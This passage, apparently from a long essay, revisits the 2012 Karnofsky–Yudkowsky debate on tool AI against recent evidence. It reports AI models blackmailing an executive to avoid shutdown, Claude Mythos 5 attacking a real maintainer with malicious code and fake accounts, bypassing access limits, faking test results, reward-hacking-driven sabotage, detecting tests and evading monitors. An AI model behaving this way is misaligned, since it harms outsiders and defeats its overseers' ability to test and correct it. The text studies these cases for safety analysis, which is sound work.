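A horizon of 12 hours does not mean that people can leave an agent alone with 12-hour tasks, because it will fail at half of them. Delegating may still be worthwhile. Suppose a person has ten such tasks, which would take her 120 hours. If she gives them all to the agent, spends an hour checking each result and redoes the five failures, she needs 70 hours. If each check takes six hours, she needs 120 and gains nothing. In general, delegating saves her time if

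*c < p × t*

where *c* is the time a check takes, *p* the agent's chance of success and *t* the time the task would take her.

This explains why people delegate some kinds of work much sooner than others. A programmer can often check code by running tests, but judging a research idea may take nearly as long as coming up with one. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. For that kind of work *p* is close to zero, so people have no reason to delegate it even if they can check the results quickly, and the model remains an adviser.

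Anthropic's Economic Index, updated in June 2026, tries to measure the split by distinguishing people who delegate a task to Claude from people who collaborate with it. In the first report, in February 2025, 43% of conversations were mainly delegation. By September 2025 the share was about half in the Claude app and 77% among businesses that connected Claude to their own software. These figures overstate how often Claude acts, because someone who asks for a finished letter has delegated the writing but may still read it before sending it. The business figure is a better measure of this, since a company's program may use the answer before anyone has seen it.

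Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees now build tools to track the agents and monitor their work. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them more than most companies do, so other offices are not like this yet, though they may be heading that way.

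*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. The original program had about 535,000 lines, or about 48,600 for each day of the work. To read that many in a ten-hour day, a person would have to read 81 lines a minute.

A supervisor at that pace has to rely on tests. Tests work well for moving an existing program, because the old version shows what the new one should do. Someone who asked for an entirely new payment system would have no old version to compare it with, and would have to decide which parts of the code to read.

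Karnofsky's rule is to drop a review once experience shows it is unnecessary. This works only if the reviewers were paying attention. Claude Code's users approve nearly every request for a single action, and people who do that may have stopped reading the requests. A company can't tell from the approval rate alone whether they have.

### Keeping tools by rule

If the market favours agents, people may have to deliberately keep AI systems as tools. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, wants to test whether the company can steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) quotes him saying that he doesn't know if this is possible. If one company tried it alone, its competitors could still drop the human reviewer.

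The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed legal limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". Systems with only one or two of these properties could continue, such as AlphaFold, which is extremely capable but does one job and doesn't act, or a driverless car, which is autonomous but only drives.

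Aguirre would mainly limit computing power, to 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. A machine running at the speed limit would reach the training limit in about 116 days. He would also set stricter safety standards for riskier systems and make developers liable for harm from those that combine all three properties, even without proof of negligence.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face opposed only full autonomy, arguing that the risks to people grow as people give up more control. Their position would allow agents that work under supervision.

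The wrapper loop makes any rule about autonomy hard to enforce. A government can't find every copy of a five-line program, and a developer who sells only a predictor can't be sure what customers will build around it. If a rule requires a person to approve every action, a company can formally comply by having an employee click "yes" each time without reviewing the action.

Limiting computing power has the advantage that large clusters of chips are much easier to find. But the limit restricts powerful tools as much as powerful agents, including the kind of tool that Karnofsky hoped would cure diseases. It also weakens as methods improve, so the government would have to keep lowering it. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after three years a developer could do within the limit what used to take 27 times the limit.

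Liability acts directly on the incentive to choose an agent over a tool, but only up to the amount a company can pay. Suppose an agent would earn a company $10 million a year more than a tool, with a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would choose the tool. But a company worth only $500 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $5 million and it would choose the agent. Compulsory insurance could close much of this gap if insurers could estimate the risk and were willing to cover it.

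Competition between countries is harder to deal with. Gwern acknowledged that regulation or fear of disaster might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to adopt them to remain. A country that required human review would be at a disadvantage to those that did not. Aguirre answers that nobody wins a race to build a machine that nobody can control. That is a strong reason for governments that share his view of the danger to agree on limits for such a machine, but a much weaker reason to restrict an agent that repairs software under one engineer's supervision.

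Limits on computing power resemble the security measures Karnofsky recommended in 2012. He was thinking of a reckless programmer whom everyone else would want to stop, but the limits would mainly restrict large companies whose customers already pay for agents. To enforce them, a government would need those customers' support, or at least their patience.

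## Whether goals appear in systems that were given none

Someone who puts a tool in a wrapper loop types in its goal. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a very capable system could end up with goals that nobody had given it.

Karnofsky saw no reason why a tool that was given no goals would develop them. He thought it was a category error to say that a tool "wants" something, so he did not expect a tool to trick anyone.

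Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in *Dreams of Friendliness*, a 2008 essay that *Superintelligence 15* quotes at length. He argues that even an oracle needs goals to decide how to think. To answer questions, a machine has to decide what to learn, what to keep from its observations and which of all possible replies to give. Almost any random arrangement of a computer's memory would do these things badly, so a machine that does them superbly must have one of the very few arrangements that can.

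He thought people overlook the need for goals because answering a question feels effortless. When a woman tells a stranger that it is 7:30, her answer depends on goals she pursued earlier, even though she doesn't seem to be pursuing anything now. She earned the money to buy the watch she looked at, and she learned to turn her head by exploring as a baby.

Karnofsky found the argument vague. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* records his reply that the argument ignored ordinary software, which suggests that a powerful optimisation process can run as a tool.

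Yudkowsky's argument shows that something must have aimed at the target, but not that the machine did. A key fits its lock because a locksmith filed it, and the key has no goals. Similarly, training can shape a network until it answers questions well. The argument applies more strongly to a system that directs its own thinking as it works, dropping one approach and trying another. Such a system is closer to the self-managing search that worried Bostrom.

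### Three meanings of "goal"

The two men were partly talking about different things. Suppose a company trains an assistant to book restaurant tables. People could mean any of three things by its goal:

| Meaning | Where to look for it | In the booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Written utility function | The program's code | There isn't one |
| Training criterion | The company's training set-up | One point for each run that ends with a confirmed booking |
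| Stable tendency | What the assistant does when circumstances change | It tries other times and other restaurants until it has a table |

A program can have stable tendencies without an instruction to pursue anything. Karnofsky was right that a program without a written utility function has no such instruction, but that alone doesn't determine how it will behave.

A system may also learn a tendency that differs from its training criterion. If every successful booking in training came with a confirmation email, the assistant could have learned to get tables or to get emails, and its scores would be the same. The difference would show only when it found a way to get an email without booking a table.

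Karnofsky warned that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions after the fact, which is a good objection to calling every pattern of behaviour a goal. But a claim that a system has a stable tendency can be tested by putting a new obstacle in the way and checking whether the system still reaches the same outcome. A river flows around a boulder on its way to the sea, but it can't flow over a hill. The more kinds of obstacle a system overcomes, the more useful it is to describe the system by its goal.

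Tendencies also differ in how long they last. The assistant might keep trying when a restaurant is full, but stop when the user tells it to, or it might ignore the user and continue. It might even still be trying to book the table the next day, when someone has asked it to book a train. Only this third case would be a lasting goal of its own, the kind that matters most for Yudkowsky's fears.

### Learning from text and learning from success

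A language model first learns to predict text. It reads "We would like a table for" and gives a probability to each possible next word. If the next word was "six" and the model gave it a probability *p*, its penalty is:

*−log₂ p*

When a language model is trained to predict text, its loss is 2 bits if it gives the actual next word a probability of 1/4 and 1 bit if it gives it 1/2, so training pushes that probability up. The text already exists, and nothing the model predicts can change what comes next. This training therefore never rewards the model for bringing about an outcome in the world, such as getting a table at a restaurant.

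Such a model can still write about people who pursue goals, but their determination comes from the text and changes with it. Asked to continue a story about a determined host, it will have him ring every restaurant in town, but if the host is lazy, he will give up after one call.

Reinforcement learning rewards results. Suppose the first restaurant is full in 40 of 100 practice runs. The model gives up in 30 of those and gets no points. In the other 10 it tries another restaurant, and it succeeds in 8. Training makes the actions in successful runs more likely, so the model tries elsewhere more often in the next round. After many rounds it hardly ever gives up.

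If the scoring program checks only for a confirmation message, a run in which the model writes that message itself also earns a point. Training then makes this behavior more likely too, even though nobody told the model to persist or to cheat.

Current models therefore differ from what either side pictured in 2012. Karnofsky understood the Singularity Institute to expect that developers would write a utility function into the system, which nobody does. But developers do reward models for success, and Karnofsky's tool was never meant to need that.

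### Effort and blackmail in the laboratory

In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues published *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which measured how fully models use their abilities to reach a goal they are given. The tasks required a model to gather information, think and carry out a plan, for example with building blocks. They used simpler subtasks to estimate each model's abilities, then compared the estimate with what the model achieved.

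Suppose random choices would produce a tower 10 centimetres high, and a model's results on the subtasks imply that it could reach 20. If it builds a 16-centimetre tower, it has achieved 6 of the 10 extra centimetres, or 60%. Everitt and colleagues found that models were fairly consistent from task to task, but most did not make full use of their abilities. Prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference.

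This distinguishes a lack of effort from a lack of ability, which a test score alone cannot do. But the researchers supplied the goal, so the results don't show whether models acquire goals of their own.

Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments came closer to testing that question. The researchers put models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one test, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96% of tests, most likely when it faced replacement or its assigned goals conflicted. Models from other companies behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions.

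Nobody had told the models to protect themselves. But the emails resembled a thriller plot, with a secret and a deadline, and a model that has learned to continue stories might have continued this one. Anthropic later took a similar view, saying it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). The company said it had removed the behaviour from newer models.

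This explanation makes a deep drive for survival less likely, but it doesn't make the behaviour harmless. A threat does the same harm to the executive who receives it even if the model learned to make threats from fiction. If the model plays the same character whenever someone threatens to replace it, it has a stable tendency to act that way, whatever the origin.

Anthropic also compared runs by whether the model wrote that the scenario was real or a test. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. If it had only been playing along with the testers, one would expect the opposite. The comparison is not conclusive, because a model's statement may not reflect what determined its behaviour.

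A 2026 follow-up by Anthropic described subtler cases, in which models altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. The motives it lists include protecting another model and influencing an evaluation. These cases are less dramatic, but researchers still set them up.

### The comparison with talking apes

In July 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), criticised this kind of work in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, for example, thought the chimpanzee Nim was making sentences until he studied films of Nim and saw that the chimpanzee was largely copying its teachers.

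Summerfield and colleagues saw the same mistakes in research on AI. Researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to the models, relied too much on striking anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. A single transcript in which a model writes about avoiding shutdown can't show how often this happens or whether a small change to the story would have prevented it.

The criticism applies well to the blackmail tests. The 96% figure comes from a scenario researchers designed to leave the model few other options, so it does not predict how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office. But the tests do show that models can take harmful steps nobody asked for, and unlike an anecdote, they compared several conditions and many models.

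AISI's later research also provides some evidence for the sceptics. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case.

### An attack that nobody staged

In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The *Incident Report* from AISI explains that AISI's testers allow access to the open internet and switch off some safety filters to find out what a model can do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

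In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated character, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, a model periodically works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then asked the model about the attack and, separately, let it continue its task.

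With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The researchers avoided much of the chimpanzee criticism by varying one thing at a time and counting the results. The attack was a stable tendency in that it persisted through large changes in the evidence. But it was not a fixed aim, since a plain instruction stopped it in 22 of 25 replays. The model behaved like the booking assistant that keeps trying despite every obstacle but usually stops when told to.

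Karnofsky could find some support for his view in the difference between the model's answers and its actions. Someone who had used Mythos 5 only to answer questions would often have received a correct warning about the attack, but the model did not act in line with that warning when it was working on the task.

### Trickery without a plan to deceive

The answers were less reliable when Järviniemi and colleagues asked simply whether the maintainer was real. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' replies. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because of a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. All 15 kinds supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model in the test.

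If each kind had been equally likely to point either way, the chance that all 15 would point towards a simulation would be:

*(1/2)¹⁵ = 1/32,768*

That calculation assumes the errors were independent, and they probably weren't. A model that starts out strongly expecting hacking exercises to be self-contained could make all 15 errors without being biased towards finishing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues preferred to call the pattern "motivated reasoning", with task completion as the likely motive, but acknowledged that their evidence on the cause was indirect.

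Anthropic had investigated a similar case in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. Its September 2026 assessment describes several passages where the model noticed signs that it was on the real internet and wrote that its next step would work whether or not that was true. An honest belief that everything was simulated doesn't explain these passages well, because the model treated the question as irrelevant to whether it should go ahead with the attack. Later, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

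These findings weaken Karnofsky's claim that there is no reason to expect trickery. A trained model can give a slanted report without intending to mislead if training has favoured reasoning that lets it carry on. Anthropic found that some of its monitoring software would have missed the library attack because the model's written reasoning led the software to treat the environment as simulated.

The other incidents in Anthropic's assessment varied. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, although it usually continued in replays. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company, and its error was mainly to assume that the exercise allowed this. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no permission.

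### What the incidents can and cannot establish

A sceptic could still object that these cases come from a very unusual setting. The developers asked for a cyberattack, switched off the safeguards and in some cases gave contradictory information about the internet. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems the model could attack. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often a model would attack anyone in normal use, and Anthropic considered such attacks unlikely.

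Models have also exceeded their limits in less aggressive work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude bypassing a restriction on data that required payment or a special access code, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that one form contained a made-up tip to the police. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents.

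Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises, each of which offered a chance to attack someone outside it. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and read its reasoning to see why it otherwise held back:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
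| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but their scores mean different things. Opus 5.5's responses mostly gave reasons for not attacking, whereas GPT-5.5's mostly gave reasons why an attack would not work, and GPT-5.5 might have tried one if it had been easier. A low rate of harmful actions can reflect either restraint or a lack of ability.

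Some models also seem to have recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently on the real internet. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. The newer Claude models did so far more often, so their better scores may come partly from recognising the test, though Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much.

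The sceptics' criticism still leaves the limited but important finding that models sometimes pursue an assigned task past limits they can describe correctly when asked. They have done so on the real internet. The evidence that models wish to survive is much weaker, and the percentages do not reliably predict behaviour in ordinary use.

### From initiative to lasting goals

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI built with current methods would have its own aims and would cause human extinction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the book's online supplement, gives MIRI's current answer to Karnofsky's tool AI idea. MIRI argues that developers grow AIs through training and do not design each part, so they cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one.

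The supplement points out that training rewards models for cheating when they can get away with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, sometimes passed programming tests by supplying the expected answers instead of writing code that solved the problem, and some users reported that it hid this from them. Longer tasks also require more initiative, and METR has found that AIs can complete increasingly long ones. *Aren't AIs just tools?* concludes that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven.

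The hacking incidents support this as a description of behavior during a task. The runs in Anthropic's assessment lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 kept finding new approaches when others failed. But a system can show initiative during a task without having a lasting goal. For example, an assistant that works all night to book a restaurant table may have no further goal involving the table once the booking is complete.

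The supplement's examples don't show that the second follows from the first, and the incidents give little sign of it. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. The company also searched about 481 million transcripts for more incidents and found nothing similar or worse.

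That search was for unauthorised internet access, so it could easily have missed a hidden long-term aim. A model that starts each run with no memory of earlier ones also has few chances to show such an aim. It would have to pursue the same outcome in unrelated tasks, and researchers would have to compare those tasks to notice the pattern.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study, provides the best experimental support for MIRI's step. The researchers trained an experimental model on real programming exercises in which it could cheat. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Rewarding the model for cheating had changed its behaviour in quite different situations.

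The same study found a way to prevent most of the spread of misconduct. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises, it still cheated but showed much less misconduct elsewhere. Cheating successfully was therefore not enough to cause the wider misconduct. How the model learned to interpret its behaviour also seems to have mattered, and developers can influence that.

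Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5's biased reasoning also fit poorly with a simple link between effectiveness and drive. The company found examples of this reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, and more training on good behaviour reduced them. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

Comparisons between model generations are also inconclusive. Attempted attacks rose from 0% to 7% to 32% as the OpenAI models in the table became more capable, but fell sharply among Anthropic's models after Mythos 5. Both trends are hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its results were fabricated, and the newer Claude models often suspected a test.

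However, a system may not need to form a lasting goal by itself, because a company can give it one. If a company tells an agent to keep the company's sales rising indefinitely, the task never ends, and the persistence the model learned for one job would apply for as long as the company runs it. The agent may still pursue the goal past limits the company thought the agent understood.

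## What each side expected about how AI would be built and tested

Much of the persistence of today's agents comes from a kind of training that neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky had in mind in 2012. Karnofsky expected engineers to copy the human method of prediction, while Yudkowsky thought a safe design would have to start from explicit mathematics. The companies that now lead the field instead trained large neural networks on text and then tested the resulting models.

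### Two plans for building an AGI

In an email that Karnofsky and Tallinn later published, Karnofsky compared prediction to arithmetic. Once people worked out how to make computers do arithmetic, computers overtook them practically overnight, because they ran a procedure people already understood, but faster and more reliably. He thought computers might overtake people at prediction in the same way.

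Karnofsky was right that prediction would be central. A language model is a predictor that learns from more text than anyone could read. But people built these models without first understanding how they make predictions, and still cannot write out how a model picks the next word in the way a programmer can write out the steps of long division. This weakens the case for tool AI, because Karnofsky expected people to be able to follow the machine's reasoning.

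In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky doubted that the brain contained one simple "predictive algorithm" for neuroscientists to read out. He wanted specialists to examine the mathematics of a design before anyone ran it, much as banks employ specialists to price interest-rate options. That plan has run into a different problem, which is that the mathematics engineers write is for training. It is exact, and includes the penalty for a wrong prediction, but people can predict little from it about what the trained network will do, such as whether a chatbot will flatter people.

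Neural networks were already improving quickly. In autumn 2012, a few months after the exchange on LessWrong, a network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The two sides met a year later, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* contains the transcript. Karnofsky brought Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in computer science.

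Yudkowsky asked of neural networks, "they lost, right?", and Steinhardt answered that they were the most popular approach at the time. Yudkowsky was referring to an earlier enthusiasm for networks that nobody could explain, and he thought researchers had since come to prefer transparent methods. Muehlhauser guessed best. He said the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would look nothing like a system designed for safety.

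Steinhardt also imagined a program that understands English as well as a person does, turns a question into logic and looks up the answer. He understood Amodei to find such a program plausible, and Yudkowsky to think that a program with this much understanding would also have goals. Yudkowsky wasn't sure he had followed Steinhardt. He said a goal-free oracle might be possible, but would take 50 years more work than Friendly AI. He argued that people and AIs would build AGI together, and that a system without goals could not have design goals. Steinhardt and Amodei pointed out that compilers and proof assistants already help programmers.

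Seven years later, GPT-3 wrote fluent English without being built on any theory of Friendly AI. If Steinhardt's summary was fair, Yudkowsky greatly overestimated what fluent language would require. But his 50-year figure referred to a complete mind that had not helped to design itself, and GPT-3 was far from that.

### AlphaZero and the chess analogy

In May 2011, Karnofsky used chess to explain why he doubted that an AGI could teach itself. He wrote that a program could in theory become superhuman at chess by trial and error, even if its makers had no deep understanding of how to win. In practice, people had worked out the right methods themselves, and he believed the same was true of the overwhelming majority of useful superhuman programs.

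DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess but no human games. It played about 44 million games against itself, repeatedly adjusting a neural network to better predict the winner and the moves its own search preferred. Within about four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. In a 1,000-game match whose results DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

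AlphaZero had done what Karnofsky thought possible in theory, and he could no longer cite the best example for his generalisation from the history of software. But AlphaZero did not resolve his main doubt, which was whether trial and error could produce general intelligence without a perfect simulation of the real world.

Language models instead acquired broad abilities from existing text. Developers later added reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks that, like chess, have a clear result. Karnofsky's comparison is therefore still a good guide to where trial and error is easy, although he was wrong about what general ability would require.

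### Reference class tennis

Karnofsky thought engineers should make an AGI safe by running it, looking at its output through a readable display, adjusting it, and automating a step only once they were confident in it. He said in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply that software developers had long worked this way, and that it was faster and safer than trying to prove a program safe before running it.

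Yudkowsky worried that Karnofsky's comparison with existing software was "reference class tennis", in which each person picks a class of past cases, says that AI belongs to it and concludes that AI will turn out the same way. Kurzweil chose technologies that improve exponentially, the economist Robin Hanson chose the farming and industrial revolutions, and Karnofsky chose software that gives advice, such as Google Maps. Yudkowsky preferred to take a particular design and ask how it would work. He added that nobody reaches AI by teaching a route planner to plan more and more things.

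Karnofsky replied that they disagreed about how useful such comparisons were. He accepted that an AGI might need a very different approach from normal software, but did not see why this would favour proof over experiment. He asked for examples of existing programs whose developers had needed to prove safety first.

One commenter gave cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software as examples. Another commenter pointed out that an encryption scheme can fail even after a hundred researchers have checked the proof. The proof treats the program as pure mathematics, but a real computer takes time to run it, and an attacker who measures that time may be able to work out the secret key.

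Yudkowsky was right that Google Maps is a poor model for an AGI. Karnofsky's request was still reasonable, because he was asking about engineering methods, and the answers he got showed that a proof, like a test, covers only the conditions someone thought to include.

### The thousand-and-first trial

At the 2013 meeting Yudkowsky explained what he thought experiments would miss. He was happy to rely on statistics when every trial came from the same barrel. If 1,000 draws produce no failure, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one fails is:

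*(0 + 1) / (1,000 + 2) ≈ 0.1%*

Test results are an unreliable guide to how an AI will behave in conditions that differ from the tests. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. At first it can do so only by making people happy, and it passes 10,000 tests. Then it becomes powerful enough to cover the world in smiley faces. Its goal is the same as before, but the programmers had misunderstood it.

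Amodei and Steinhardt thought this AI would be very strangely built, because it would have to understand people in detail yet pursue an absurdly crude goal. Steinhardt added that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that an AI's wrong beliefs are exposed when it fails, but a wrong goal need not make it fail. A program that predicts that things fall upwards soon stops working, while one with a slightly wrong goal works perfectly well.

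That is a strong answer to Steinhardt, and reward hacking has since illustrated it, as when a model understands its task but fakes a test result. But developers have found many of these faults in weak systems, early enough to study them. Yudkowsky had said he would be much more optimistic if AI disasters grew gradually, in a way people could "plot on neat charts", but he did not expect that. So far the incidents have been fairly gradual, though nobody has yet tested a system of the kind he feared.

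Karnofsky agreed that the philosophical problems needed solving, but he thought the right laboratory for them was one where "you're able to poke your AI". By August 2015 his organisation, GiveWell, was somewhat less confident in trial and error. Its *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) warned that a highly capable system might learn and change too quickly for this approach to work. Engineers can show that a bridge is safe because they know its properties and its limited uses, but it was unclear how to show this for an agent that works almost anywhere.

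### What testing has caught, and what it may miss

AI companies now work much as Karnofsky recommended, and testing has caught serious problems. In tests set in fictional companies, researchers saw models resort to blackmail before anyone reported a case from a real company. In simulated hacking exercises, Claude Mythos 5 attempted attacks on outsiders, but its successor, Mythos 5.1, almost never did. Tests have also missed problems, including the flattery in the 2025 update to ChatGPT.

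Karnofsky thought the first step, running the system, would be harmless because a tool only displays its results. But testers have to let an agent act to learn how it behaves, so the test itself can cause harm, as when AISI's hacking exercise in July 2026 led to the attack on a stranger's software project.

A newer difficulty is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), which describes the model's safety testing, reported more signs than before that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

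Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test. The testers run 500 trials:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour the testers should expect to see | Chance that all 500 trials look clean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | About 1 in 24,000 |
| Half | 1% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 0.2% | 37% |

If the model recognises nine in ten tests, the company has more than a one-in-three chance of finding no faults. Frequent faults would still show up. A model that misbehaved in 40% of real tasks would misbehave in about 4% of these trials, or 20 of the 500.

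Testers can't correct for this by multiplying their results by ten, because recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail less often when it wrote that the scenario was a test, but Mythos 5 attacked the project after writing that its maintainer was simulated. Records of ordinary use are a better check on rare faults if someone knows what to search for, but they reveal a fault only after it has occurred.

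This is a mild version of the change of context that Yudkowsky described. It makes a clean test result weaker evidence than Karnofsky's method requires, especially for rare and serious faults. Proof is still not a practical alternative, because nobody can yet prove how a large trained network will behave. LawZero's 2026 safety argument comes closest, but it depends on two quantities that nobody can compute.

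### Whether better tools made the early theory pointless

Karnofsky's strongest objection to starting with theory was that it was too early. In a 2011 phone call, he compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He expected people with narrower AIs to overtake the institute.

Tallinn agreed that this was possible, but said they could not simply assume such a team would exist, any more than they could assume that an asteroid would hit the earth that afternoon. He added that most of the narrow AI developers he had met knew nothing about the safety problem. Karnofsky answered that many scenarios were plausible, such as a "philosopher AI" that could only do philosophy, but at a superhuman level, and would quickly make the institute's existing work moot.

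Whether to wait for AI tools depends on how long they are available before a dangerous system appears. Suppose ten researchers work for ten years without AI, and later tools make each researcher 20 times as productive. The same ten people could then repeat that work in six months. If a dangerous system appears a year after the tools do, the early work saved little. If it appears after three months, researchers who had waited for the tools would have finished only half of that work.

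AI now takes part in alignment research. In Tigges and colleagues' study, for example, AI agents wrote the descriptions of individual neurons. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. These systems supply a lot of labour but, on this evidence, much less of the judgement that a philosopher AI would need.

MIRI's theoretical research lost its central place for other reasons. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It did not say that AI had done the research for it or that the alignment problem had gone away.

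Amodei came closer to predicting what happened. On the 2011 call he suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might soon produce insights that changed everyone's idea of intelligent systems, and he wondered whether the institute's work would still be relevant. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except perhaps at Google, and considered neuroscientists and start-ups more likely sources. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the start-up OpenAI built the GPT series on it.

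Some of the old questions remain more relevant than the mathematics. In 2013 Yudkowsky described an agent whose goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible. If someone switches it off, the stack will be lower, so it has a reason to put its hand in front of the switch. He asked for a design that would not give the agent that reason.

Steinhardt first proposed a program that checks an input every thousand steps and stops if it reads a one. Yudkowsky replied that this was a property of the machine the agent runs on, and that the agent could build itself another machine. The blackmail experiments, in which a model learned that someone planned to shut it down, concern much the same problem of an AI avoiding shutdown. Karnofsky was largely right that the early theory would be of little use to the people who built advanced AI, but he was wrong about why, and the problem the theory addressed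 remains.

### The odds of 2011

Tallinn had put the full tool scenario below 10% because it contained "too many ANDs": a tool had to come first, have no side effects and never be used to build another kind of AGI. If the three conditions were independent and each had a 46% chance, the chance of all three would be:

*0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.097*

To reach the 99% that Tallinn attributed to Karnofsky, each condition would need a probability of about 99.7%. The conditions are probably related, since a developer careful enough to build a tool might also be careful about how people used it, so multiplying their probabilities may give too low a figure. Even so, Tallinn's low estimate looks much better in 2026, because the leading systems already work as agents and help write the code for their successors.

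Karnofsky never fully accepted the 99% figure. In his last email, besides his main forecast about narrow AI, he raised another "very strong possibility", that the whole framework was wrong and the conversation would seem silly in 50 years. After 15 years it does not seem silly, although neither man accurately predicted what the AI would be like.

Tallinn also gave at least a 10% chance to AGI within two decades, or by June 2031. Karnofsky replied that this did not sound unreasonable. When he put AGI "far" in the future, he meant that many useful narrow AIs would come first, even if AGI arrived within 20 years. No system yet meets Tallinn's definition of AGI, which required outdoing the best human teams at every intellectual task, but with more than four years left, 10% now looks cautious.

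### How the participants changed their minds

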